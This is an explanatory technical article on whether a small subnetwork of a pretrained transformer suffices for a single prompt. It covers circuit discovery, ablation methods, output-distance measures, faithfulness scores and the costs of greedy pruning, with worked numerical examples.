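# Prompt-specific sparsity in pretrained language models: does a small subnetwork suffice for one input?

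## What it means for one prompt to need only part of a model

Prompt-specific sparsity is the property of a language model that a small part of it, chosen to suit one particular prompt, gives nearly the same output on that prompt as the whole model does. A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a great deal of text, to predict how a text goes on. In ordinary use it runs all its layers on every prompt, whether the prompt is a line of a nursery rhyme or a question about tax law, and much of that work may make no difference to the answer. Experiments can settle how much: switch parts of the network off, leave the weights as they are, and measure how far the output moves. (Engineers build some models, called mixtures of experts, to run only a few of their blocks for each piece of text. Prompt-specific sparsity concerns the sparsity that nobody built in.)

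The answer matters first to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They typically explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, the few components that produce it and the connections among them. This method relies on the idea that networks might implement their capabilities via small circuits, which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls the circuit hypothesis. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats sparsity as something to establish before circuit analysis can be meaningful. If an ordinary prompt needed most of the network, a diagram of a dozen components would leave out most of the computation.

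Whether a small subnetwork suffices for one prompt also matters to people who want models to run faster, since they could skip the parts that make no difference to that prompt. They also need a way to predict which parts to skip before those parts run, using little computation, because finding the subnetwork by trial removal takes many runs of the full model.

### A transformer as a running sum

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. This vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

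The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, a head gives a weight to every token up to and including $i$, adds up their vectors in those proportions, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, and a block typically has about four times as many neurons as the vector has entries.

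Neither block replaces the vector that came in. Each adds its output to it:

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\,l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{\,l}$$

where $x_i^{\,l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ and $h$ runs over the heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this growing vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

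After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, and the results are the probabilities of the next token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum with one term for each component:

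$$\text{logits} = x_n^{0} W_U + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{Attn}_n^{\,l,h}\, W_U + \sum_{l} \mathrm{MLP}_n^{\,l}\, W_U$$

An MLP block's output is also a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is the neuron's activation times a fixed vector.

This makes removal possible. If a head's term is deleted, the stream is still a vector of the right length, so every later block still has something to work on. In a network where each layer passed on only its own output, blanking one layer would leave the next with no information about the prompt. Removal is also thorough, because the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. An experimenter can also remove a single connection by deleting a term from the input of one later component while leaving it in place for the others.

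The effects of removing terms do not add up the way the terms themselves do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the logit for "Paris" is 8, made up of 1 from the embedding, 3 from a head and 4 from a later MLP block. Subtracting the head's term leaves 5, but the MLP block's input included the head's output, and without it the block might add only 1, making the true result 2. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that although a late vector is trivially a sum of everything before it, any early change passes through non-linear blocks, so no simple rule gives the change at the end. Modern transformers also normalise the vector before each block works on it, so deleting one term changes the scale of those that remain. The model therefore has to be run again to find out what a deletion does.

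### The smallest set that will do

Take a prompt $x$, a list $C$ of the components that may go (all the attention heads, for example) and a fixed way of switching a component off. Let $P(\cdot \mid x)$ be the full model's probabilities for the next token, and $P_S(\cdot \mid x)$ the probabilities when only the components in the set $S$ stay on. Choose a distance $D$ between two such distributions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The central quantity is then

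$$k(x,\varepsilon) = \min\{\, |S| : S \subseteq C,\; D\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, P_S(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

$k$ is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the full model's output on this prompt. A mask identifies this subnetwork by listing a one for each component kept and a zero for each component removed. The model is sparse on $x$ when $k$ is a small fraction of the number of components in $C$, though the cutoff for "small" is a matter of judgment. Kervadec and colleagues instead fix the number of connections and look for the subnetwork of that size whose prediction is closest to the full model's. Repeating this for every size gives $k$ as the smallest size at which the distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

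The result of the formula depends on several choices, most of all on the kind of component counted. A claim that 10% of a model suffices is therefore meaningless unless the component is specified. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 32 layers to remove, or 1,024 heads. Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 connections in such a model on a prompt of 100 tokens, because they treat what a head carries from each token to each other token as a separate connection. If a prompt needed exactly one head in every layer, it would need 100% of the layers but only about 3% of the heads. Papers also define connections differently. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) define them between whole heads and MLP blocks, and find 386,713 in a small Llama model regardless of prompt length.

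How many components a prompt needs also depends on how the others are switched off. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it adds, while replacing the output with an average keeps whatever the head adds regardless of the prompt, so fewer other components may have to stay. The tolerance matters too. A lax one can require only that the most likely next token stay the same, while a strict one can require the whole distribution to match to within a percentage point.

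Then there is the search. Nobody can try every subset: 1,024 heads have more than $10^{308}$ of them. Practical methods take short cuts, and a short cut can stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

- $v_1$ computes $x_2$
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$
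- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1
- $v_6$ computes $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0

The network combines all six with the same operation $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Suppose a search has reduced the network to $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Removing any one of them spoils the output, so a search that tries one removal at a time stops with three components. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together, because $v_1$ alone yields $x_2$. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ also yields $x_2$, and it is minimal because removing either component or both spoils the output. It is still not the minimum, which is $v_1$ alone.

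If a search finds a subnetwork of size 50 within the tolerance, then $k$ is at most 50, however crude the method, but failing to find a small subnetwork shows very little. Wu and Barez ran a standard method on single prompts and on the whole task those prompts came from, with the same limit on connections. The single-prompt circuits recovered less of the model's performance, on average, than the task circuit. Since the task circuit was also a candidate for each prompt, the shortfall seems to come from the method. Wu and Barez explain it the same way, noting that scores from one prompt are noisy and that scoring connections one at a time ignores how they act in combination.

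### Every input, one task, one prompt, one token

Papers use the word "sparse" for claims of quite different strength. What separates them is how often the set of kept components may change.

Static pruning permanently removes the same components for every input, which is safe only if one small set serves every input the model will meet. Good average performance after pruning is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Earlier studies reviewed in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning hurts performance much more on some classes and atypical examples than on others, so the removed components may have mattered for only a few inputs.

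A claim about a task allows only one set for all of the task's prompts. In the standard example, indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task is a human concept, represented by a dataset of examples. The usual procedure returns a single circuit for the dataset, which assumes that the model has a single mechanism for the task. Researchers also tend to score the circuit over the whole dataset, so a circuit can score well and still fail on particular sentences.

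Prompt-specific sparsity allows a different subnetwork for each prompt. Wu and Barez describe the difference as one between global interpretation, which examines how a model implements a skill, and local interpretation, which traces how it answered one query. Token-level sparsity also lets the subnetwork change from one token to the next. A single mask for a 200-token answer has to work for all 200 predictions, while a per-token mask has to work for only one. Some methods for faster inference work at this level, choosing which heads or layers to skip for each token.

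With the same tolerance on every prediction, a set that serves every input also serves each prompt, and a set that serves a whole answer also serves each token in it. The reverse inferences fail. "There is a small set that works for every prompt" and "for every prompt there is a small set that works" differ only in word order, but the second can be true when the first is badly false. Here are two imaginary models with ten attention heads each:

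| Imaginary prompt | Heads needed in model A | Heads needed in model B |
|---|---|---|
| A line of a nursery rhyme | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| A sum in arithmetic | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| A line of Python code | 5 and 6 | 1 and 3 |
| All three together | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each prompt needs 20% of the heads in either model. Together, the three prompts use 60% of the heads in model A, the most that three such prompts can use. If we add a recipe that needs heads 7 and 8 and a legal clause that needs heads 9 and 10, every head in model A is in use, so static pruning can't remove any. In model B, seven heads are unused on all of the first three prompts.

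### Sufficient, necessary, modular

The definition of $k$ is based on sufficiency. A set of components is sufficient for an output if it gives that output with everything else switched off. It is necessary if switching off only that set loses the output. When components are redundant, a set can be sufficient without being necessary. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) considers two components that do the same job. Removing either has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect. In the extreme case, either component is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary.

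This idea of necessity is easily confused with a stronger one. Kervadec and colleagues describe necessity as whether the kept connections are the only ones that can produce the output, and they test it by removing those connections and checking whether the output degrades. In the toy network, a component can pass this test without being the only route to the output. Switching off $v_1$ loses the output because the other five components cancel to 0. But $v_2$ and $v_4$ alone still give $x_2$. They fail in the larger network only because $v_3$ and $v_5$ cancel them.

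Modularity is a relation among many inputs, so a single prompt cannot exhibit it. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform, with each module specialised for one purpose and reused whenever that purpose comes up. *Sparse but Not Simpler* distinguishes two sides of this definition. Structural modularity is how cleanly the network's weights fall into clusters, and functional modularity is whether different functions use separate parts. The functional sense is the one that bears on prompts. Pfeiffer and colleagues report mixed evidence for ordinary networks. Clustering studies found modular patterns among neurons, but Csordás and colleagues (2021) found that networks tend not to reuse a given subnetwork for similar subtasks.

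Models A and B in the table are equally sparse on every prompt, but only A looks modular, at least on the prompts listed. A network can also be modular without being sparse. For example, it could have one half for code and the other for prose, with every prompt using all of the relevant half.

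## Switching a component off and comparing the outputs

The later blocks of a transformer work on the sum of what the earlier components wrote, so an experimenter who removes a component has to decide what the later blocks will receive instead. Zero is only one of the options. Write $a(x)$ for a component's output on the prompt $x$, and $\mathcal D$ for a set of prompts. The common methods put the following values where $a(x)$ would have been:

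| Method | Value in place of $a(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Layer skipping | 0, for every head and the MLP block in one layer |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of $a(x')$ over the prompts $x'$ in $\mathcal D$ |
| Corrupted-prompt replacement | $a(x')$, where $x'$ is an altered copy of $x$ |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage, on average, over $\mathcal D$ |

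Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Suppose that one head marks John as the repeated name in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Replacing the head's output with a neutral value removes that fact, which is deletion. Using a value from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name gives the model a false fact, which is spoofing, and the model may well answer "John". Other heads may still mark John, and then the later layers get a mixture of signals that no training text ever produced. Only the damage from deletion shows that the model needed the head.

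### What each method takes out and leaves in

To skip a layer, an experimenter passes the vector that enters it straight to the next layer. Because each component only adds to the residual stream, this is the same as zeroing all the layer's heads and its MLP block at once. The skip keeps everything the earlier layers added, but it removes both the layer's response to this particular prompt and any routine processing it does on every prompt. The routine part may be large. Oskin (2026) estimates in *Through the Looking Glass* that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear transformation of the vector it received, whatever token the model is about to predict. The next layer was trained on vectors that included this contribution, so a wrong answer after a skip may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information about the prompt.

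Zero ablation removes a single component by setting its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no inherent reason for zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a neuron has the value 5.2 on this prompt and 5 on average. Only the 0.2 is specific to the prompt, but zeroing removes all 5.2 and gives the later layers a value far from those they usually receive.

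The choice between zeroing units and setting them to a mean value matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method when applied to the same units. Across grammatical phenomena, the two losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose activations average close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero. The best-studied circuit, for indirect object identification, is also from GPT-2.

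Mean ablation avoids the problem of the 5.2 by replacing it with the average, 5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the average deletes what varies across $\mathcal D$ and preserves what is constant across it. What is preserved therefore depends on the choice of prompts. If $\mathcal D$ holds only sentences about two people and a gift, the averages can carry the information that a name comes next, and the subnetwork no longer has to work that out. An average over general web text would carry much less of this information.

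An average can also be a value the component never takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that the values of most attention neurons they examined (the individual entries of a head's output before its last matrix) cluster around zero, but a minority do not, and a few have two peaks. The mean of a two-peaked neuron can fall in the gap between the peaks. They propose "peak ablation", which replaces a neuron's value with its most common one instead of its average.

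Replacing a component's activations with those from a corrupted prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on an altered copy of the prompt, stores the activations, and inserts them wherever a component is off. (Resample ablation is the broader term for using activations from another input, whether or not it resembles the original.) In one prompt from Wu and Barez, Amy and Laura get a snack, Laura decides to give it away, and the model must name the recipient. The corrupted copy replaces the second "Laura" with "Nicholas", which removes the information that Laura is the repeated name. Both prompts share the sentence structure and the two candidate names, so that information remains available through the components that are off. The subnetwork has to supply only the difference between the prompts, which can be a much smaller task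 than producing the answer without the shared information.

The corrupted prompt therefore determines which part of the task the subnetwork captures. On multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged, so the connections that survive are those that relate the question to the options. They contrast this with *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, which changes the labels from (A) to (D) into (1) to (4). In their view, the connections that survive this change mostly match labels and have little to do with finding the answer.

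Activations taken from another prompt are closer to normal use than zeros, because they occurred on a real prompt. But they carry that prompt's content, so spoofing is always a risk. Li and Janson think that keeping most tokens identical between the two prompts reduces the risk of contradictory signals, and that this is the main reason the method is popular. They object, however, that the inserted value depends on $x$, so it can leak information that the ablation should have removed. They also object that a person has to design a suitable corruption for each kind of prompt, which may be hard or impossible for ordinary text.

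Optimal ablation is their alternative. It uses one constant for all prompts, the one that leaves the output as close as possible to the full model's:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\; \mathcal L\big(P_a(\cdot\mid x'),\, P(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here $P_a$ gives the model's probabilities with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures distance. No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB*, for example, starts at the component's average output over the task's prompts and trains for up to 1,000 steps.

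Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, and no other method that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Any such method draws its replacement from a distribution independent of $x$, and the average loss over many draws can't be lower than the loss from the single best value. The constant carries no more information about the individual prompt than zero does, so Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this excess was most of the total. For the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zeroing.

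If $\mathcal D$ contains only the prompt $x$, the best constant is $a(x)$ itself, so the "ablated" model is the same as the full model. The constants therefore have to come from a wider set of prompts, and they will preserve whatever those prompts have in common. The best constants also depend on which other components are off. Li and Janson consider it intractable to retrain them for every candidate subnetwork, which makes optimal ablation awkward for searches that remove one component after another.

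None of the five methods is guaranteed to remove a piece of information from the network. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this for a single direction in a layer, which is smaller than a component. Jiang trained a linear classifier to read a variable from one layer of a small sequence model, deleted the direction the classifier used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. The second classifier did as well as the first in every case he checked, because the layer also held the variable in other directions. Redundant heads pose the same problem, because when one is switched off, the other can still supply the same information.

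### Four measures of the same output

After switching components off, the next step is to decide whether the answer has changed. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The probabilities below are invented examples of what a full model and one of its subnetworks might output.

| Next token | Full model, $P$ | Subnetwork, $P_S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.32 |
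| Lyon | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Rome | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Nice | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| London | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The top-token criterion requires only that the most likely token stay the same:

$$\arg\max_t P(t) = \arg\max_t P_S(t)$$

"Paris" is the most likely token in both columns, so the subnetwork passes. Always choosing the most likely token would give the same output as before, but sampling from the probabilities would now give a wrong answer about two times in three. The criterion can therefore be too lax, but it can also be too strict. If the full model gave its two leading tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, moving 0.006 from the first to the second would change which one leads, and the subnetwork would fail.

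Logit difference compares a correct token $y$ with one chosen wrong token $y'$. Because softmax divides by a common total, the difference is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD}(P) = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y')}$$

With Lyon as the wrong token, the difference is $\ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08$ for the full model and $\ln(0.32/0.04) = 2.08$ for the subnetwork, so by this measure the subnetwork reproduces the model perfectly. With Rome as the wrong token, the difference falls from 2.77 to 0.29, and the subnetwork keeps about 10% of the model's preference. The measure suits tasks with one natural wrong answer, such as the other name in the sentence about the shop. On an ordinary prompt, the choice of wrong token is arbitrary, and the measure doesn't count any probability that moves to other tokens.

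Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the full model's probabilities as weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{P_S(t)}$$

The probabilities of Paris and Lyon both fell by a factor of 2.5, so together they contribute $0.90 \times \ln 2.5 = 0.82$. The probabilities of the other three tokens rose, and they contribute $-0.18$. The total KL divergence is 0.64 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). KL is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

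Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P_S) = \tfrac12 \sum_t |P(t) - P_S(t)|$$

In the example, the total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.48 + 0.06 + 0.19 + 0.17 + 0.18) = 0.54$. This is the amount of probability that moved between tokens. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions on any group of tokens, in this case Paris and Lyon, whose combined probability fell from 0.90 to 0.36. The distance is always between 0 and 1, which makes a tolerance easy to interpret.

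KL is more sensitive than total variation to tokens that the subnetwork nearly rules out. Suppose that Lyon's probability falls further, from 0.04 to 0.0004, and London's rises by the same amount. Total variation increases only from 0.54 to 0.58, but KL increases from 0.64 to 1.10. A small KL does guarantee a small total variation, by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For example, if KL is 0.02 nats, at most a tenth of the probability has moved.

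### Scoring a subnetwork on a single question

Papers on circuits usually convert such a measure into a fraction of the model's performance recovered. Let $L$ be any performance measure, such as the logit difference. Write $L_M$ for the full model's value on the question, $L_S$ for the subnetwork's, and $L'$ for the full model's value on the corrupted prompt. The normalised faithfulness score is

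$$\mathrm{NFS} = \frac{L_S - L'}{L_M - L'}$$

The formula gives 1 when the subnetwork matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt, but the value can fall outside that range. On a dataset built for one task, the model's average performance is high on the real prompts and low on the corrupted ones, so the denominator is large. For a single exam question, the denominator may not be large, as Wu and Barez show with three questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. For these questions, $L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

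| Question | Full model, $L_M$ | Corrupted prompt, $L'$ | Circuit, $L_S$ | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the third question the model is nearly certain of the right option. It also does well on the corrupted prompt, where the question is missing, and Wu and Barez suggest that it favours an option because of its position in the list. The circuit leans slightly towards the wrong options. Its score is

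$$\mathrm{NFS} = \frac{-0.13 - 0.53}{0.96 - 0.53} = \frac{-0.66}{0.43} \approx -1.53$$

The published figure is −1.57, presumably because the inputs in the table are rounded. A recovery of −150% has no clear meaning. The first question's score is above 2 because the denominator is only 0.12, which magnifies a modest deviation. In the second question, the model does better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative and a circuit that does worse than the full model scores above 1.

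Wu and Barez replace NFS with normalised deviation faithfulness, which measures the distance from the full model in either direction and stops at zero:

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M - L_S}{L_M - L'}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

For the third question, the deviation is $0.96 + 0.13 = 1.09$, which is 2.53 times the gap of 0.43. The minimum caps this ratio at 1, so NDF is 0. The two scores agree whenever NFS lies between 0 and 1. An NFS of 1.3, which would look like more than full recovery, becomes an NDF of 0.7.

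This removes the absurd values, but the score still depends on the corrupted prompt. The circuit for the first question misses the model's value by 0.14 and scores 0, while a miss of the same size on the third question would score 0.67 because the gap there is larger. Wu and Barez find that randomly chosen circuits average between 0.1 and 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so an average for real circuits has to be compared with that range rather than with zero. NDF also can't detect changes that $L$ doesn't measure. If $L$ is the logit difference between Paris and Lyon, the subnetwork in the earlier example would score a perfect 1 even though more than half of the probability had moved.

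### The same prompt, sparse or dense

In a small enough network, the effect of the ablation method on the count can be determined exactly. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a hand-written program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the token positions it carries. Resampling replaces the connection's value with one from another input that contains the same positions, so the connection can be removed, whereas zero ablation erases the positions, so the connection must be kept. The smallest sufficient subnetwork therefore differs between the two methods, even though the network, prompt and output are the same. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task.

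Real models show the same dependence. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and measured the KL divergence from the full model. With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the divergence was 32% lower than with corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling from unrelated prompts of the task. A circuit therefore needs fewer connections to stay within a fixed divergence under optimal ablation than under the other methods. The choice of method also affects how good the circuit that researchers traced by hand for this task appears. Under the older methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less divergence than the hand-traced one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% less.

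The replacement methods have no fixed order of severity, so a result under a harsh one can't serve as an upper bound for the others. Pochinkov and colleagues switched off a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% with means, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with activations from random text. Oskin found a very different pattern in a model built like GPT-2 small. He kept only the components that his method had picked out for each prediction and replaced the rest. The predicted token stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

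Oskin's explanation is that much of what a model's components write pushes against the token it finally predicts. In this model, the opposing contributions total twenty times the net push in the token's favour. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set removes both opposing and supporting contributions, which can leave the token's logit higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns that a subnetwork can score well under zero ablation because the attention heads that interfered with it are gone. Zeroing was therefore the most lenient method when Oskin removed nearly all components, although it did the most damage when Li and Janson removed one at a time. A small subnetwork that passes a top-token test under zero ablation is weak evidence of sparsity until it also passes with means or borrowed activations in place of zeros.

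The choice of replacement values also affects necessity tests, though published comparisons disagree about how much. When Oskin removed the chosen components and left the rest running, the prediction changed in 74% to 81% of cases, whichever replacement he used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much wider spread for the neurons most important to language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Replacing their activations with values from altered prompts lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, while replacing them with their means lowered it by 6.2.

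The ranking of search methods also changes with the type of ablation. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that picked components well when ablation substituted values from another input did much worse under zero ablation. A prompt can therefore seem to need many components only because the search ranked them for one type of ablation and the test used another.

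## Greedy pruning by sensitivity, step by step

A component's sensitivity is how much switching it off changes the output. To look for a small subnetwork, greedy pruning removes the least sensitive component, measures the sensitivity of the rest again, and repeats. The method is greedy because it always takes the step that looks best at the moment and never undoes one.

### The loop and its cost

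The experimenter first chooses the kind of component, the ablation method, the distance $D$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The procedure for a prompt $x$ is then:

1. Run the full model on $x$ and record its output, $P(\cdot\mid x)$. Put every component in the kept set $S$.
2. For each component $c$ in $S$, run the model with $c$ switched off, along with everything removed so far.
3. Score $c$ by the distance between the two outputs, $s(c\mid S) = D\big(P(\cdot\mid x),\, P_{S\setminus\{c\}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$.
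4. If the lowest score is above $\varepsilon$, stop and return $S$. Otherwise, remove the component with the lowest score.
5. Go back to step 2.

Every score measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output, not from the previous round's. Otherwise, fifty removals that each moved the output by one percentage point could move it by fifty points in total without any of them exceeding a two-point tolerance.

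When the loop stops, removing any one remaining component would push the output outside the tolerance. Removing two together might still keep it within the tolerance. In the toy network from Hadad and colleagues, for example, a search stops at $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ although $v_1$ alone is enough. An experimenter can catch some of these cases by continuing to prune until no components are left, then picking the smallest subnetwork along the way whose output is within the tolerance. In the toy network, removing $v_2$ pushes the output outside the tolerance, but removing $v_3$ next brings it back.

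With $N$ components, the first round takes $N$ forward passes (runs of the model on the prompt), the second takes $N-1$, and so on. Leaving aside the one pass that records the full output, the total is

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

Pruning 32 layers this way takes only 528 passes. Pruning the same model's 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks takes 558,096. At 50 passes a second, that is about three hours for one prompt and more than eight months for 2,000 prompts. For the 5,022,103 connections that Kervadec and colleagues count on a 100-token prompt, the total is about 12.6 trillion passes. The early rounds take the most passes, so stopping after removing half the components still takes about three quarters of the total.

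Greedy pruning still takes far less computation than trying every subset. *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for removing 8 of 32 layers. There are about 10.5 million possible subsets, but the greedy loop needs only $32 + 31 + \dots + 25 = 228$ evaluations. The paper gives 216, which is an arithmetic slip. On one A100 graphics processor, the eight rounds took 227.5 seconds in total, falling from 35.7 seconds for the first to 23.3 for the last.

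### Scoring every component only once

The simplest shortcut is to rank the components by their first-round scores and remove them in that order without measuring again. This takes $N$ passes instead of $N(N+1)/2$. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) prune this way in *On the creation of narrow AI* and also call it greedy, so a method described as greedy may or may not update its scores.

Scoring once goes wrong when components duplicate each other. Suppose that the model's answer holds as long as its margin, the logit of the correct token minus that of the best wrong one, is above 0. Three components determine the margin:

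$$\text{margin} = -1 + 3\max(A,B) + C$$

Each letter is 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is off. A and B have the same function. The full model's margin is 3, and each score below is the change from that value.

| Components already off | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | – | 4 | – |

In the first round, A and B both score 0 because each can make up for the other's removal. A search that scores only once removes A and then B, which lowers the margin to 0 and loses the answer. Undoing the last step leaves B and C. If the search rescores after removing A, B's score is now 3, so it removes C instead and leaves B alone with a margin of 2.

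Real layers interact in a similar way. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped the layers of four language models in twos and tested every way of removing up to six groups (four in the largest model). They could therefore compare each search method with the true optimum. Their measure of interaction between two groups $i$ and $j$ is the cost of removing both minus the costs of removing each alone:

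$$\mu(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

For A and B in the toy example, it is $3 - 0 - 0 = 3$. In the language models, it was positive for nearby groups, apart from a few critical ones, and faded over about three to six layers. The groups with the lowest individual scores tend to lie close together, so scoring only once selects neighbours, and removing them together does more damage than the sum of their individual scores.

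With four groups removed, scoring once gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Greedy search with rescoring found the exact optimum for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and number of groups removed. Su and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that searching gains little over scoring once. The comparison with exact optima is evidence against that view, at least for these four models. However, the optima come from averages over Wikipedia text, and the groups might interact more or less on a single prompt.

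Adding a correction for each pair of components does not solve the problem. Su and colleagues predicted the harm from removing a set of components using the individual and pairwise terms. Removing any one of the critical groups, most of which are near the input, does so much harm that removing a second adds little. The pairwise terms for these groups are therefore large and negative, so the method predicts little harm from removing many of them at once. The sets it selected were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the optimum.

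### Estimating the scores from gradients

An experimenter can also estimate all the scores without ablating anything. Let $a_c$ be a component's output on the prompt, $\tilde a_c$ the value that would replace it, and $m$ a single number computed from the model's output, such as the margin. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_c$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as each entry of $a_c$ changes. Multiplying it by the size of the replacement gives the first-order Taylor estimate of the effect:

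$$m(\tilde a_c) - m(a_c) \;\approx\; (\tilde a_c - a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every component. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so computing all 1,056 scores takes about as much as three forward passes. Michaud and colleagues use an equivalent formula with weights in place of outputs when real ablation would take too long. The score for a single connection uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component.

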